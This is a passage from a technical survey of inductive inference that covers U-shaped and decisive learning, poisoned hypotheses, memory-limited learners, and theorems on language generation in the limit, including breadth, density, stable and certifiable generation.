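If the learner must answer with a position in the original list, weak monotonicity makes the family unlearnable, for the same reason as with the languages $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$ in the previous section. If the program halts after more than $j$ steps, position $j$ describes $I_k$, although the target may still be the finite language. A weakly monotone learner could not switch from that guess to the finite language, and it would have to solve the halting problem to avoid the guess. Without the constraint, the overgeneralising learner from the previous section needs at most two mind changes, because there is only one finite language to switch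 to for each $k$.

Lange and Zeugmann (1993), in *Learning Recursive Languages with Bounded Mind Changes*, proved the first separation of this kind, and Lange (1994), in *The Representation of Recursive Languages and Its Impact on the Efficiency*, strengthened it. Some families can be learned with two mind changes using their own list of languages, but cannot be learned weakly monotonically even if the learner may reorder or redescribe the languages. Others can be learned with one mind change if the learner may guess languages outside the family, but cannot be learned weakly monotonically if it may not.

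### When a bold guess saves revisions

Letting a learner retract part of an earlier guess can lower the maximum number of mind changes, but it doesn't reduce the number on every text. In the family of four languages, guessing $X_k$ early reduces the maximum from three changes to two. On the text for $J_k$ with $a^k b^{101}$, however, the same guess leads to one more change than the cautious method and makes the learner temporarily reject a correct string that it had accepted. The early guess may be worthwhile if each revision is very disruptive, but if users act on accepted strings at once, the extra revision under monotonicity may do less harm than the temporary rejection.

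The gaps proved with halting computations also depend on the learner's limited computing power. If a learner could tell whether and when program $k$ halts, it would need only one mind change for the four languages, even under monotonicity. It could wait until the text contained either $a^k c^x$ or a string with more than $x$ letters $b$. The first leaves only $X_k$ and $Y_k$ as candidates, and the second leaves only $I_k$ and $J_k$. In both cases the learner can guess the smaller language and switch to the larger one if necessary.

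Lange and Zeugmann asked for a condition that identifies exactly which families gain from relaxing a constraint. Chains of subsets provide a partial test. If a constrained learner needs at most $m$ mind changes and the class contains a chain of $m+1$ languages, relaxing the constraint cannot lower the worst-case number of mind changes. In the family of four languages, the longest chains have only two members, such as $X_k \subsetneq Y_k$, so this test does not rule out a reduction.

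## Deciding whether a learner may return to a hypothesis or forget its data

The overgeneralising learner for the languages $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$ sometimes abandons a correct hypothesis. On a text for $I_k = \{a^k b, a^k b^2, \ldots\}$, it first guesses $I_k$, switches to a finite language $F_{k,d}$ when it finds that program $k$ halts, and returns to $I_k$ when a long enough string appears. This pattern of learning, unlearning and relearning is called a *U-shape*. Researchers have asked whether a learner ever needs U-shapes and how much past data it needs to remember.

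### Children who say "speaked"

The question about U-shapes came from developmental psychology. *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning* (Case and Moelius, 2008) gives the example of a child who correctly uses "spoke" as the past tense of "speak", later says "speaked", applying the regular ending to an irregular verb, and finally returns to "spoke". Psychologists have found similar curves in how children recognise faces and how they understand temperature and weight.

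The past-tense curve became a test case in a dispute between researchers who explain language learning by rules, often innate ones, and those who explain it with neural networks. Most of their work is about how the curve arises. In *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, Carlucci and Case ask instead whether some tasks are impossible to learn without such a curve.

### Five restrictions on return

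Let $h_i$ be the learner's hypothesis after $i$ examples of a text for the target $L$. Each restriction below applies to a learner that identifies the class in the limit and must hold for all $i \leq j \leq k$ on every text for every language in the class.

| Restriction | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-U-shaped | If $L(h_i) = L(h_k) = L$, then $L(h_j) = L$ |
| Strongly non-U-shaped | If $L(h_i) = L(h_k) = L$, then $h_j = h_i$ |
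| Decisive | If $L(h_i) = L(h_k)$, then $L(h_j) = L(h_i)$ |
| Strongly decisive | If $L(h_i) = L(h_k)$, then $h_j = h_i$ |
| Cautious | $L(h_j)$ is not a proper subset of $L(h_i)$ |

The first two restrictions protect only correct hypotheses. Decisiveness also forbids returning to a wrong language, and the "strong" versions forbid rewording as well. The next table shows how the restrictions apply to four runs in which the target is the set of positive even numbers and the learner keeps its last hypothesis forever.

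| Hypotheses in order | Non-U-shaped | Strongly non-U-shaped | Decisive | Strongly decisive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 2, of 4, of 2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Multiples of 2, then numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Multiples of 4, of 6, of 4, of 2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Multiples of 1, of 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Poisoning a hypothesis

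The learner for $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$ can avoid its U-shape by changing its first hypothesis. Instead of $I_k$, it outputs a program that lists $a^k b, a^k b^2, \ldots$ while running program $k$, one string per step. If program $k$ never halts, this hypothesis describes $I_k$ and is correct. If program $k$ halts, the listing program adds the string $c$, which belongs to no language in the family, and stops. The hypothesis was therefore wrong from the start, so the learner can move to some $F_{k,d}$, and later to $I_k$, without ever having abandoned a correct hypothesis.

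Kötzing and Palenta call this technique *poisoning*. A hypothesis that the learner might later abandon is written so that it becomes wrong if and only if the learner abandons it. The technique works for every class that a learner $M$ can identify in the limit, provided the new learner may output any listing program.

The new learner keeps a finite sequence $\sigma$ of examples. At each step it tries short sequences $\tau$ made from the data so far. If appending $\tau$ to $\sigma$ would change $M$'s hypothesis, the new learner appends $\tau$ and then all the data so far. As in the proof of the locking-sequence lemma, this can happen only finitely often, and the final $\sigma$ is a locking sequence for the target.

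The new learner's hypothesis is a program $p(\sigma)$ that lists the language of $M(\sigma)$. Meanwhile, the program searches for a sequence of the strings it has listed that would make $M$ change its hypothesis after $\sigma$. If it finds one, it poisons the list in one of two ways, where $\mathbb{N}$ stands for the set of all strings:

- If $\mathbb{N}$ is not in the class, the program goes on to list every string, so it describes $\mathbb{N}$.
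- If $\mathbb{N}$ is in the class, the program adds the strings of a tell-tale for $\mathbb{N}$ and stops. The result is a finite set that contains the tell-tale, so it cannot be in the class.

A poisoned hypothesis is therefore always wrong. If $p(\sigma)$ is correct for the target $L$, then it is not poisoned, so no further data from $L$ would change $M$'s hypothesis after $\sigma$. The new learner therefore never extends $\sigma$ again and keeps $p(\sigma)$ forever. The final $\sigma$ is a locking sequence, so its hypothesis is correct and unpoisoned. This means the new learner identifies the class and is strongly non-U-shaped. Neither of the first two restrictions makes any class unlearnable in the limit.

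### Why decisiveness has a cost

The learner just described may not be decisive, because if it poisons with $\mathbb{N}$, it may guess $\mathbb{N}$, then some other language, then $\mathbb{N}$ again. Baliga, Case and colleagues proved in *When Unlearning Helps* (2006) that for some classes no construction can avoid returning to an abandoned language.

Their class does not include $\mathbb{N}$, and every finite set of numbers is contained in all but finitely many of its languages. For such a class, one can modify a decisive learner so that it never guesses $\mathbb{N}$. If the original learner ever guesses $\mathbb{N}$, some further data must make it abandon that guess, and a decisive learner cannot return to it. One can therefore start the learner as if it had already read all the data up to that point. It still identifies every language that contains those data, and one can treat the finitely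 many other languages separately.

It remains to defeat every learner that never guesses $\mathbb{N}$. For each such learner, one of two cases applies:

- For some $x$, the learner never guesses $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{x\}$ on data without $x$. The class then includes $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{x\}$, which the learner fails to identify.
- After some finite sequence $\sigma$, the learner guesses a language $W$ that contains all the numbers in $\sigma$ and at least one more. The class then includes $W$ and a finite set $D$ that contains the numbers in $\sigma$ but not all of $W$. After $\sigma$, an adversary presents a text for $D$ until the learner guesses $D$, and then a text for $W$. The learner guesses $W$, $D$ and $W$ again.

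The hard part is to include such languages for every learner while keeping the whole class identifiable. Kötzing and Palenta do this by ranking the learners. Their construction can reassign languages reserved for a lower-ranked learner to a higher-ranked one, and they show that it still eventually defeats every learner.

Decisiveness can cause a loss only if the class lacks $\mathbb{N}$ and every finite set is contained in some language of the class. If the class includes $\mathbb{N}$, Kötzing and Palenta make each poisoned hypothesis describe a different language outside the class, so the learner never returns to one. If some finite set is contained in no language of the class, one can add $\mathbb{N}$ to the class, because a learner can guess $\mathbb{N}$ once that whole set has appeared. The second case covers the family of languages $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$, since none of them contains both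 $ab$ and $aab$.

Carlucci, Jain and colleagues (2006) show in *Variations on U-shaped learning* that a learner can also be made decisive if its hypotheses always fit the data so far. Every identifiable indexed family has such a learner, because one can test each hypothesis and, if it does not fit, replace it with a list of the examples seen. Requiring decisiveness therefore excludes no identifiable indexed family if the learner may output any listing program.

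When each possible target has just one description, avoiding U-shapes is as hard as being decisive. *Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (2024) proves this for learners that identify a mathematical structure rather than a language. A non-U-shaped learner never abandons the correct description, so one can forbid it to reuse any description it has abandoned. This fails for languages because a learner cannot generally tell whether a new program describes a language it has already abandoned.

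### Cautious learning and the map

A cautious learner can never overgeneralise, because after guessing a proper superset of the target it could not move down to the target. The conversion that turns a weakly monotone learner into a conservative one requires only that the learner never overgeneralises, so it also works for cautious learners with decidable hypotheses. Kötzing and Palenta prove the same for arbitrary listing programs, contradicting an exercise in the 1986 textbook by Osherson, Stob and Weinstein.

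To prove the converse, they delay each hypothesis of a conservative learner until that hypothesis has listed all the data it was based on. Whenever the learner then changes its mind, some example lies outside the old hypothesis but inside every later one. No later hypothesis can equal the old one or be a subset of it, so the learner is both cautious and strongly decisive.

A learner that may not move from a hypothesis to a finite proper subset can learn exactly what a conservative learner can, whereas forbidding only moves to infinite proper subsets does not reduce what a learner can learn. The second result follows from poisoning, in which a program stops listing strings as soon as it finds that its own strings would make the learner change its mind. The language is then finite, so it has no infinite subsets.

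For languages that a program can list, Kötzing and Palenta's map has two chains, in which every inclusion is strict:

$$\text{strongly monotone} \subset \text{monotone} \subset \text{strongly decisive} \subset \text{decisive} \subset \text{in the limit}$$

$$\text{strongly monotone} \subset \text{conservative} \subset \text{strongly decisive}$$

Cautious and weakly monotone learning have the same power as conservative learning, and both kinds of non-U-shaped learning have the same power as identification in the limit. Monotone and conservative learning are incomparable. Strongly decisive learners can learn more than conservative ones. The family of $I_k$ and $F_{k,d}$ shows this, since the learner with the poisoned first hypothesis never returns to a hypothesis it has abandoned.

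### When learners need U-shapes

Poisoning treats a change of hypothesis as a sign that the old one was not final. This sign is unreliable for a behaviourally correct learner, which may switch between equivalent correct hypotheses forever. Carlucci and Case report that some classes are behaviourally correctly learnable only with U-shapes. The proof again forces the learner to conjecture $W$, then $D$, then $W$.

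Vacillatory learners, which may alternate forever among finitely many correct hypotheses, gain nothing from this freedom unless they make U-shapes. Carlucci, Case and colleagues (2005) prove this in *Non U-Shaped Vacillatory and Team Learning* with a short simulation. Suppose a vacillatory learner $M$ makes no U-shapes. A second learner copies each hypothesis that $M$ outputs for the first time and ignores repetitions. Once $M$ has output a correct hypothesis, all its later ones are correct, and only finitely many of them are new. The second learner therefore settles on one correct hypothesis, so the class was already identifiable in the limit.

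One class that requires U-shapes uses numbers both as elements of languages and as codes for grammars. It contains every language for which at least one of its two smallest elements, and no other element, codes a grammar for that language. A learner can compare the grammars coded by the two smallest elements with the data and output whichever currently agrees with the data up to a larger number. That number eventually stops growing for a wrong grammar but grows without limit for a correct one. If both grammars are correct, the learner may switch between them forever.

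Case's results on vacillation imply that no learner can identify this class by settling on one hypothesis. The simulation therefore implies that every learner that succeeds on it by alternating between at most two correct grammars must make U-shapes. A behaviourally correct learner can avoid U-shapes on every class learnable with two grammars, but not on every class learnable with three.

### Forgetting the order of the examples

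The hypothesis of a *set-driven* learner depends only on which strings have appeared. The hypothesis of a *partially set-driven* learner can also depend on how many examples it has read, but not on their order or how often each string appeared. The learner that computes greatest common divisors is set-driven, because order and repetition do not affect a greatest common divisor.

Fulk showed that partially set-driven learners can identify every class that is identifiable in the limit. Set-driven learners cannot, because once they have seen every string of a finite language, the set of examples stops changing and so does their hypothesis. For $F_{k,d}$, the hypothesis must therefore be correct as soon as all the strings have appeared, even if the learner would have needed longer to find out whether program $k$ halts.

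The earlier proof that no conservative learner can identify this family therefore also applies to set-driven learners. If the hypothesis for the set $\{a^k b, \ldots, a^k b^z\}$ already lists $a^k b^{z+1}$, the learner can never correct it when the target is $F_{k,z}$. A partially set-driven learner avoids this problem by using the number of examples to decide how long to run program $k$. Doskoč and Kötzing quote Fulk's comment that "it is worthwhile to have some time to think over one's experiences".

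Surprisingly, requiring a set-driven learner to be conservative as well rules out no further classes, as Kinber and Stephan had shown. Kötzing and Palenta strengthened the result by also making the learner cautious and strongly decisive. They trim each hypothesis so that it lists further strings only as long as adding them to the data would not change the learner's output. Every later hypothesis then contains a string that the earlier one lacked.

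### A learner that needs to know the order

Behaviourally correct learners can usually learn just as much when they are partially set-driven, meaning that they use only the set of examples and the number presented so far. Strongly monotone learners do not need the number either. Doskoč and Kötzing found that monotone learners, which may drop only wrong strings from their hypotheses, do need the order of the examples.

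They arrange numbers in infinitely many rows and let each row be a language in the class. Suppose a partially set-driven monotone learner $M$ reads row $j$ from left to right. At some point its hypothesis must contain the next number in the row before that number has appeared. Let $x_j$ be the first such number and $S_j$ the part of the row before it. The class also contains

$$E = S_0 \cup S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \cdots \quad\text{and}\quad K_k = S_0 \cup \cdots \cup S_k \cup \{x_k\} \quad\text{for } k \geq 1.$$

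If $M$ reads $S_k$ first and then $S_0, \ldots, S_{k-1}$, the target may be $K_k$. Monotonicity then requires $M$ to keep $x_k$ in its hypothesis. $M$ cannot distinguish this order from $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_k$, so its hypothesis must contain $x_k$ after that sequence too. But $S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots$ is a text for $E$, which contains none of the $x_k$, so $M$ is wrong infinitely often on it.

A learner with access to the order can succeed and even settle on a single hypothesis. It first guesses the whole row containing the first example, say row $j$. If only numbers from lower rows follow, it keeps $x_j$. Once a number from a higher row appears, it can drop $x_j$, because no language that still fits contains $x_j$. It then guesses $E$, and switches to $K_k$ if $x_k$ appears.

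The effect of preventing a learner from using the order of the data depends on the success criterion. If the learner must settle on one hypothesis, even strongly monotone learners lose power.

### Remembering only the last hypothesis

An *iterative* learner computes its next hypothesis from its previous one and the newest example. The learner that computes greatest common divisors is iterative, since it needs only the previous divisor and the new number. Case and Moelius note that the pattern languages can be learned iteratively, as can unions of up to $k$ pattern languages for any fixed $k$.

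An iterative learner can store old examples by encoding them in the wording of its hypothesis, but it must stop doing so when it converges. This makes some simple classes unlearnable for it. One such class contains the set $P$ of positive integers and every finite set that includes 0. A learner with full memory can learn this class by guessing $P$ until 0 appears and then guessing the set of numbers it has seen.

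Suppose an iterative learner could identify the class, and let $\sigma$ be a locking sequence for $P$. Choose two positive numbers $x$ and $y$ that are not in $\sigma$. The learner has the same hypothesis after $\sigma, x$ as after $\sigma, y$. If 0 then appears forever, the learner outputs the same hypotheses in both cases, although the two targets differ. Counting the examples would not help with this class, because both sequences have the same length, but Case and Moelius show that it does help with some other classes.

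Iterative learners don't need U-shapes. *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information* (Kötzing and Seidel, 2020) shows that other restrictions affect iterative learners differently from learners with full memory. Requiring an iterative learner to be decisive, cautious or weakly monotone doesn't reduce what it can learn. Its learning power does fall if it must be strongly non-U-shaped, strongly decisive, conservative, monotone or strongly monotone. Strongly non-U-shaped, strongly decisive and conservative learning plausibly have this effect because they limit rewording hypotheses, which is how an iterative learner stores data.

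The map also implies that a learner with full memory can conservatively learn every class that an iterative learner can learn. This is because an iterative learner can be made cautious, and with full memory a cautious learner can be made conservative.

Under some tighter memory limits, learners need U-shapes to identify certain classes. Carlucci and Case describe learners that remember only which of $c$ memory states they are in, not their data or last hypothesis. Allowing U-shapes makes no difference with two states, but with three, a learner can identify some class that no non-U-shaped learner can identify with any number of states fixed in advance. U-shapes are again unnecessary if the number of states only has to be finite on each text.

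Another kind of learner sees only the current example but may ask whether particular strings have appeared before. For some classes, one such question per step is enough if U-shapes are allowed, but no fixed number is enough without them. Carlucci and Case left open whether U-shapes are also necessary for an iterative learner that may store a fixed number of past examples, a model they consider closer to human memory. They conjecture that U-shapes are necessary, except perhaps when that number is very small.

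### What the theorems can say about children

The theorems show that a U-shape does not necessarily mean a learner is badly designed, but they do not show that children need one to learn the past tense. U-shapes are unnecessary for a child who remembers all its data and settles on one grammar, but may be necessary for a child who alternates among equivalent grammars or has certain memory limits. Carlucci and Case acknowledge that nobody can currently observe which grammar a person is using.

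The formal definition also requires the first hypothesis to be correct for the whole language. A child who says "spoke" may have memorised a few verbs without learning a correct grammar of English, in which case the later "speaked" would not make a U-shape in the formal sense. Carlucci and Case defend the assumption as an idealisation and suggest that biological constraints could lead a child to a correct grammar early. The past-tense evidence alone does not show that this happens, since it concerns individual verb forms.

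The proofs and the usual account of how children learn the past tense both involve a conflict between a finite list and a general rule, but the order of events also differs. In the proofs, the learner starts with a general rule, retreats to a finite list, and returns to the rule. In the usual account of the past tense, the child starts with a memorised list, applies a rule too widely, and then combines the rule with its exceptions.

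Many of the classes that require U-shapes are artificial, because their languages contain codes for their own grammars. Case has argued that where a self-referential example exists, natural ones exist too. He draws a comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, for which mathematicians took more than forty years to find natural examples. His argument is a reason to look for natural classes that require U-shapes, but it is not evidence that the class of human languages is one of them.

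### The restrictions compared

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the effects apply to computable learners that identify languages in the limit from text and may output any listing program.

| Constraint | Definition in a phrase | Effect on learning power |
|---|---|---|
| Non-U-shaped | Never abandons a correct language | None, also for iterative learners; a loss for behaviourally correct and vacillatory learners |
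| Strongly non-U-shaped | Never even rewords a correct hypothesis | None with full memory; a loss for iterative learners |
| Decisive | Never returns to an abandoned language | A loss with full memory; none for iterative learners |
| Strongly decisive | Never returns to the language of an abandoned hypothesis, even in new words | A greater loss than decisiveness with full memory; also a loss for iterative learners |
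| Cautious | Never moves to a proper subset of an earlier guess | The same loss as conservative learning with full memory; none for iterative learners |
| Partially set-driven | Knows the set and number of examples, but not their order | None by itself; a loss for monotone learners, including behaviourally correct ones |
| Set-driven | Knows only the set of examples | A loss, but then conservative, cautious and strongly decisive learning cost nothing more |
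| Iterative | Knows only its last hypothesis and the newest example | A loss |

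## Choosing a weaker goal when identification is impossible

If no learner can identify a class from text, and labelled examples are unavailable, the analyst can ask the learner for less. The main alternatives differ in what they give up:

| Goal | What must hold from some step on | What the learner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Every output is a new string of the target | A description of the target, and possibly most of its strings |
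| Generation with approximate breadth | The learner can produce all but finitely many strings of the target, and nothing else | Finitely many strings |
| List identification | One of $k$ guesses is correct at every step | A choice between the guesses |

Two classes show how these goals differ. The *gap class* contains the set $\mathbb{N}$ of positive integers and, for every $i$ in $\mathbb{N}$, the set $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$, which lacks only $i$. The *threshold class* contains the set $\mathbb{Z}$ of all integers and, for every integer $i$, the set $\{i, i+1, i+2, \ldots\}$. Neither class is identifiable, because $\mathbb{N}$ has no tell-tale in the first and $\mathbb{Z}$ has none in the second.

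### Generating without identifying

A *generator* reads a text for an unknown target $K$ and outputs a string $a_t$ after each example. Let $S_t$ be the set of strings among the first $t$ examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define success as

$$\exists t^*\ \forall t \geq t^*:\quad a_t \in K \setminus S_t.$$

The generator receives no feedback on whether its outputs are valid. Every language in the class must be infinite, because a generator would run out of new strings in a finite one. This requirement excludes Gold's family of initial segments. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the definition that also counts the generator as successful once no unseen string remains.

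**Theorem (Kleinberg and Mullainathan).** For every countable class of infinite languages, some generator succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

Generating unseen strings is easy for the threshold class. Once 7 has appeared in the data, every candidate that fits also contains 8, 9, 10 and so on, so the generator can safely output any of these that is still unseen. In general, a generator can safely output any unseen string that belongs to all the candidates that fit the data.

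The gap class has no such strings. After the examples 2 and 5, the candidates include $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$ for every other $i$, so no number except 2 and 5 belongs to all of them. The generator therefore has to output numbers that might be wrong, but only finitely many of them may actually be wrong.

### The algorithm and a run on the gap class

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language on the list *critical* at step $t$ if it fits $S_t$ and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that fits $S_t$. At step $t$, their generator works as follows:

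1. Take the first $t$ languages on the list and discard those that do not fit the data.
2. Find the critical languages among the rest.
3. Take the last critical language and output its first unseen string, in some fixed order of all strings. If no language fits, output anything.

Suppose the list is $\mathbb{N}, \mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}, \mathbb{N}\setminus\{2\}, \ldots$, the target is $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{4\}$, and the text begins 2, 5, 3, 6, 7, 1.

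| Step | Example | Languages that fit, among the first $t$ | Last critical language | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $\mathbb{N}$ | $\mathbb{N}$ | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | $\mathbb{N}$, $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | $\mathbb{N}$, $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | 4 | no |
| 4 | 6 | $\mathbb{N}$, $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | 4 | no |
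| 5 | 7 | $\mathbb{N}$, $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$, $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{4\}$ | $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$ | 4 | no |
| 6 | 1 | $\mathbb{N}$, $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{4\}$ | $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{4\}$ | 8 | yes |

At step 5 the target fits the examples so far but is not critical, because it is not a subset of $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$. The example 1 rules out $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}$, and every later output is valid. If the target had been $\mathbb{N}$, every output would have been valid, but the generator could never have determined that no number was missing.

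In the proof for an arbitrary class, each language listed before the target either contains the whole target or lacks some string of it. If it lacks a string, the text eventually presents that string, which rules the language out. Once all such languages are ruled out, the only earlier languages that still fit the text are supersets of the target, so the target is critical from then on.

The critical languages also form a shrinking chain, because each must be a subset of all the critical languages before it. Once the target is critical and among the first $t$ languages, the last critical language is the target or a subset of it. Any string from that language is therefore valid. The generator doesn't need to know where in the chain the target lies, which identification would require.

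A computer may be unable to check whether one infinite language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare languages only on the first $m$ strings of a fixed list and increase $m$ until they find a string to output. A language that looked critical may fail the comparison as $m$ grows, in which case the algorithm falls back to an earlier one. This can happen at most $t-1$ times within step $t$, so the search ends. The algorithm tests only whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list, and makes no queries about the target.

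### Covering the whole target is as hard as identifying it

A generator can meet this definition by producing only a small part of the target. In the threshold class, a generator that always outputs a number larger than any seen so far is never wrong. But if the target is $\mathbb{Z}$ and the text starts at 0, it never outputs a negative number.

To study coverage, researchers let the generator output an infinite set of strings $G_t$ at each step. The output is valid if $G_t \subseteq K$. The strongest requirement, *exact breadth*, is that $G_t$ eventually contains every unseen string of the target. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that exact breadth is achievable for a class if and only if the class is identifiable. A learner that has identified the target can generate all of it. Conversely, if $G_t \cup S_t$ is the whole target, a learner with unlimited computing power can guess the first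 language on the list that equals this set.

*Approximate breadth* lets $G_t$ omit finitely many unseen strings. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that this requires only a weaker form of Angluin's condition, in which each language $L$ must have a finite subset $T$ such that if a language in the class contains $T$ and is a proper subset of $L$, it lacks only finitely many strings of $L$.

The gap class meets this condition because its languages differ in at most two numbers. A suitable generator outputs the set of all numbers above the largest one seen so far. Each output omits only finitely many numbers, and all outputs are valid once a number above the missing one has appeared in the text.

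The threshold class does not meet the condition. An adversary can present 0, 1, 2 and so on until $G_t$ contains no negative number, which must happen because the target might be $\{0, 1, 2, \ldots\}$. It then presents $-1$ and more positive numbers until $G_t$ contains nothing below $-1$, and continues in the same way. This produces a text for $\mathbb{Z}$ on which $G_t$ lacks infinitely many integers at infinitely many steps $t$.

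The regular languages fail this condition too, so giving up finitely many strings does not help with them. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently found a similar limitation for what they call exhaustive generation.

### How much of the target a generator can cover

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei asked what fraction of the target a generator can guarantee to cover. List the strings of $K$ as $k_1, k_2, k_3, \ldots$, for example by frequency, and let $O$ be the set of all strings that the generator ever outputs. The *lower density* of $O$ in $K$ is

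$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \ldots, k_n\}|}{n}.$$

The even numbers, for instance, have density 1/2 in $\mathbb{N}$. On some classes the original algorithm achieves only density zero. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) restates the pair's earlier theorem that a better generator guarantees density 1/2 for every countable class, and that no generator can guarantee more. This limit holds even if the generator knows the target, because it gets credit only for strings that it outputs before the adversary presents them. With one output per example, the adversary can claim about half of the strings. With $C$ outputs per example, the limit is $C/(C+1)$.

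A generator can have high density and still omit long stretches of the target. If it covers all of $\mathbb{N}$ except the blocks from $2^k$ to $2^k + k$, its density is 1, although the missing blocks grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure *lower Banach density*, the fraction covered in the worst of all sufficiently long intervals. In this example it is zero. They proved that for some countable classes, every valid generator leaves arbitrarily long intervals of the target almost empty.

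Their next paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), gives a formula for the best local density that a generator can guarantee for each target. This value can be anything from 0 to 1/2. When the strings lie along a line, one generator achieves the best value for every target in the class. In two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, improving the guarantee for one target can require weakening it for another.

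Tell-tales also help determine when the full value of 1/2 is possible. Languages are removed from the class in rounds, with each round removing every language that has a tell-tale among those left. If the strings lie along a line, Kleinberg and Wei's result guarantees local density 1/2 for each target removed after finitely many rounds. Both example classes are empty after two rounds, since the first leaves only $\mathbb{N}$ or $\mathbb{Z}$.

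A generator can also achieve higher coverage if it is allowed rare mistakes. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, allow infinitely many invalid outputs as long as their share of all outputs tends to zero, as it does for a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This helps most when the adversary withholds much of the target. If the adversary reveals almost none of it, the guaranteed coverage approaches 1, whereas the known guarantee for generators that eventually stop making mistakes approaches 0. Strauss and colleagues also show that when the text is complete, letting any fixed fraction of outputs repeat earlier strings is enough for full coverage.

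### Generators that stop changing

The generator that outputs all numbers above the largest one seen never settles, because the largest number keeps growing. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, introduced *stable generation*, which requires

$$\exists t^*\ \forall t \geq t^*:\quad G_t = G_{t^*} \subseteq K.$$

This limits changes of output as identification in the limit limits changes of hypothesis. They left open which classes allow it. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues answered that question in October 2026, in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, with a condition that resembles Angluin's.

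The comparison is easier with an equivalent form of the tell-tale condition. A learner with unlimited computing power can identify a countable class exactly when one can choose a finite set $T_L \subseteq L$ for each language $L$ in the class so that no two different languages each contain the other's set. These sets are tell-tales, because if some $L'$ in the class satisfied $T_L \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$, then $L$ would also contain $T_{L'}$, which the condition forbids. Conversely, given tell-tales for a class listed as $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, one can obtain such sets by adding to each $T_{L_n}$, for every earlier $L_m$ that does not contain $L_n$, a string of $L_n$ that is not in $L_m$.

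| | Identification in the limit | Stable generation |
|---|---|---|
| If $T_L \subseteq L'$ and $T_{L'} \subseteq L$, then … | $L = L'$ | $T_L = T_{L'}$ |
| Languages with the same finite set … | do not exist | have infinitely many strings in common |

A stable generator thus only has to identify the target's group of languages. At each step it looks for a language $L$ with $T_L \subseteq S_t \subseteq L$ and outputs the strings common to all languages whose finite set is $T_L$. Once all of $T_K$ has appeared, the target $K$ passes this test. Any other $L$ that passes contains $T_K$, and $K$ contains $T_L$, so $T_L = T_K$. The output is therefore the same whichever language the generator finds, and it is a subset of $K$.

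Mansouri and colleagues prove that every stable generator yields such sets by adapting the construction behind the locking-sequence lemma. Their version always chooses the earliest suitable continuation in a fixed order, and the strings in the final sequence form the language's finite set. If two languages each contain the other's set, the construction makes the same choices for both and ends with the same sequence. The generator's output after that sequence therefore lies in both languages.

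By this condition, the gap class has no stable generator. Let $T$ be the finite set for $\mathbb{N}$. For every $i$ outside $T$, the language $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$ contains $T$, and $\mathbb{N}$ contains the finite set for $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$. All these languages must then have the same set $T$, but the only numbers common to all of them are those in $T$.

The threshold class has a stable generator, which outputs all numbers from the first example upward and never changes. A class can therefore allow stability or approximate breadth without the other, since the gap class allows only approximate breadth and the threshold class allows only stability. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator can have both only if the class is identifiable.

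### Generators that know when they are right

A stable generator may be unable to detect that it has settled. Mansouri and colleagues call generation *certifiable* if the generator eventually marks its output as valid, and does so only when the output lies inside every language that fits the data. Certifiable generation is possible for a class exactly when each language $K$ in the class has a finite subset $T_K$ such that the languages in the class that contain $T_K$ have infinitely many strings in common. In the threshold class, $T_K$ can consist of any single number in $K$.

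Certifiable generation is stricter than stable generation, since a generator can keep its output once it has certified it. It is more lenient than *uniform generation*, which fixes in advance how many distinct examples are enough for the whole class. Raman, Li and Tewari studied uniform generation in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). Each goal in the following table can be achieved for more classes than the one above it.

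| Kind of generation | A class that allows it but not the kind above |
|---|---|
| Uniform | (strictest) |
| Certifiable | All sets $\{2, 4, \ldots, 2i\} \cup A_i$, where $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ are infinite sets of odd numbers with no number in common |
| Stable | All sets $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$, without $\mathbb{N}$ |
| In the limit | The gap class |

For the class in the second row, a single odd number is enough to identify the target, but the text may begin with arbitrarily many even numbers. The class in the third row is identifiable, and a learner that has identified its target can generate from it forever. The learner still cannot certify that any new element belongs to the target, because after any finite set of examples the remaining candidates have only those examples in common.

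Every identifiable class of infinite languages allows stable generation. The converse is false. The erasing pattern languages are not identifiable over alphabets of two to four letters, but Mansouri and colleagues prove that this class allows stable generation over every finite alphabet of at least two letters, if every pattern contains a variable.

The finite set for each language contains its first two strings, ordered from shortest to longest. For the pattern $0x_01x_0$, these are 01 and 0010. Inserting a 0 in two places turns the first string into the second, and inserting more 0s in the same places gives 000100, 00001000 and so on. Every pattern language with the same first two strings contains all of these, so the generator can output them without finding the pattern.

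### Asking about the target

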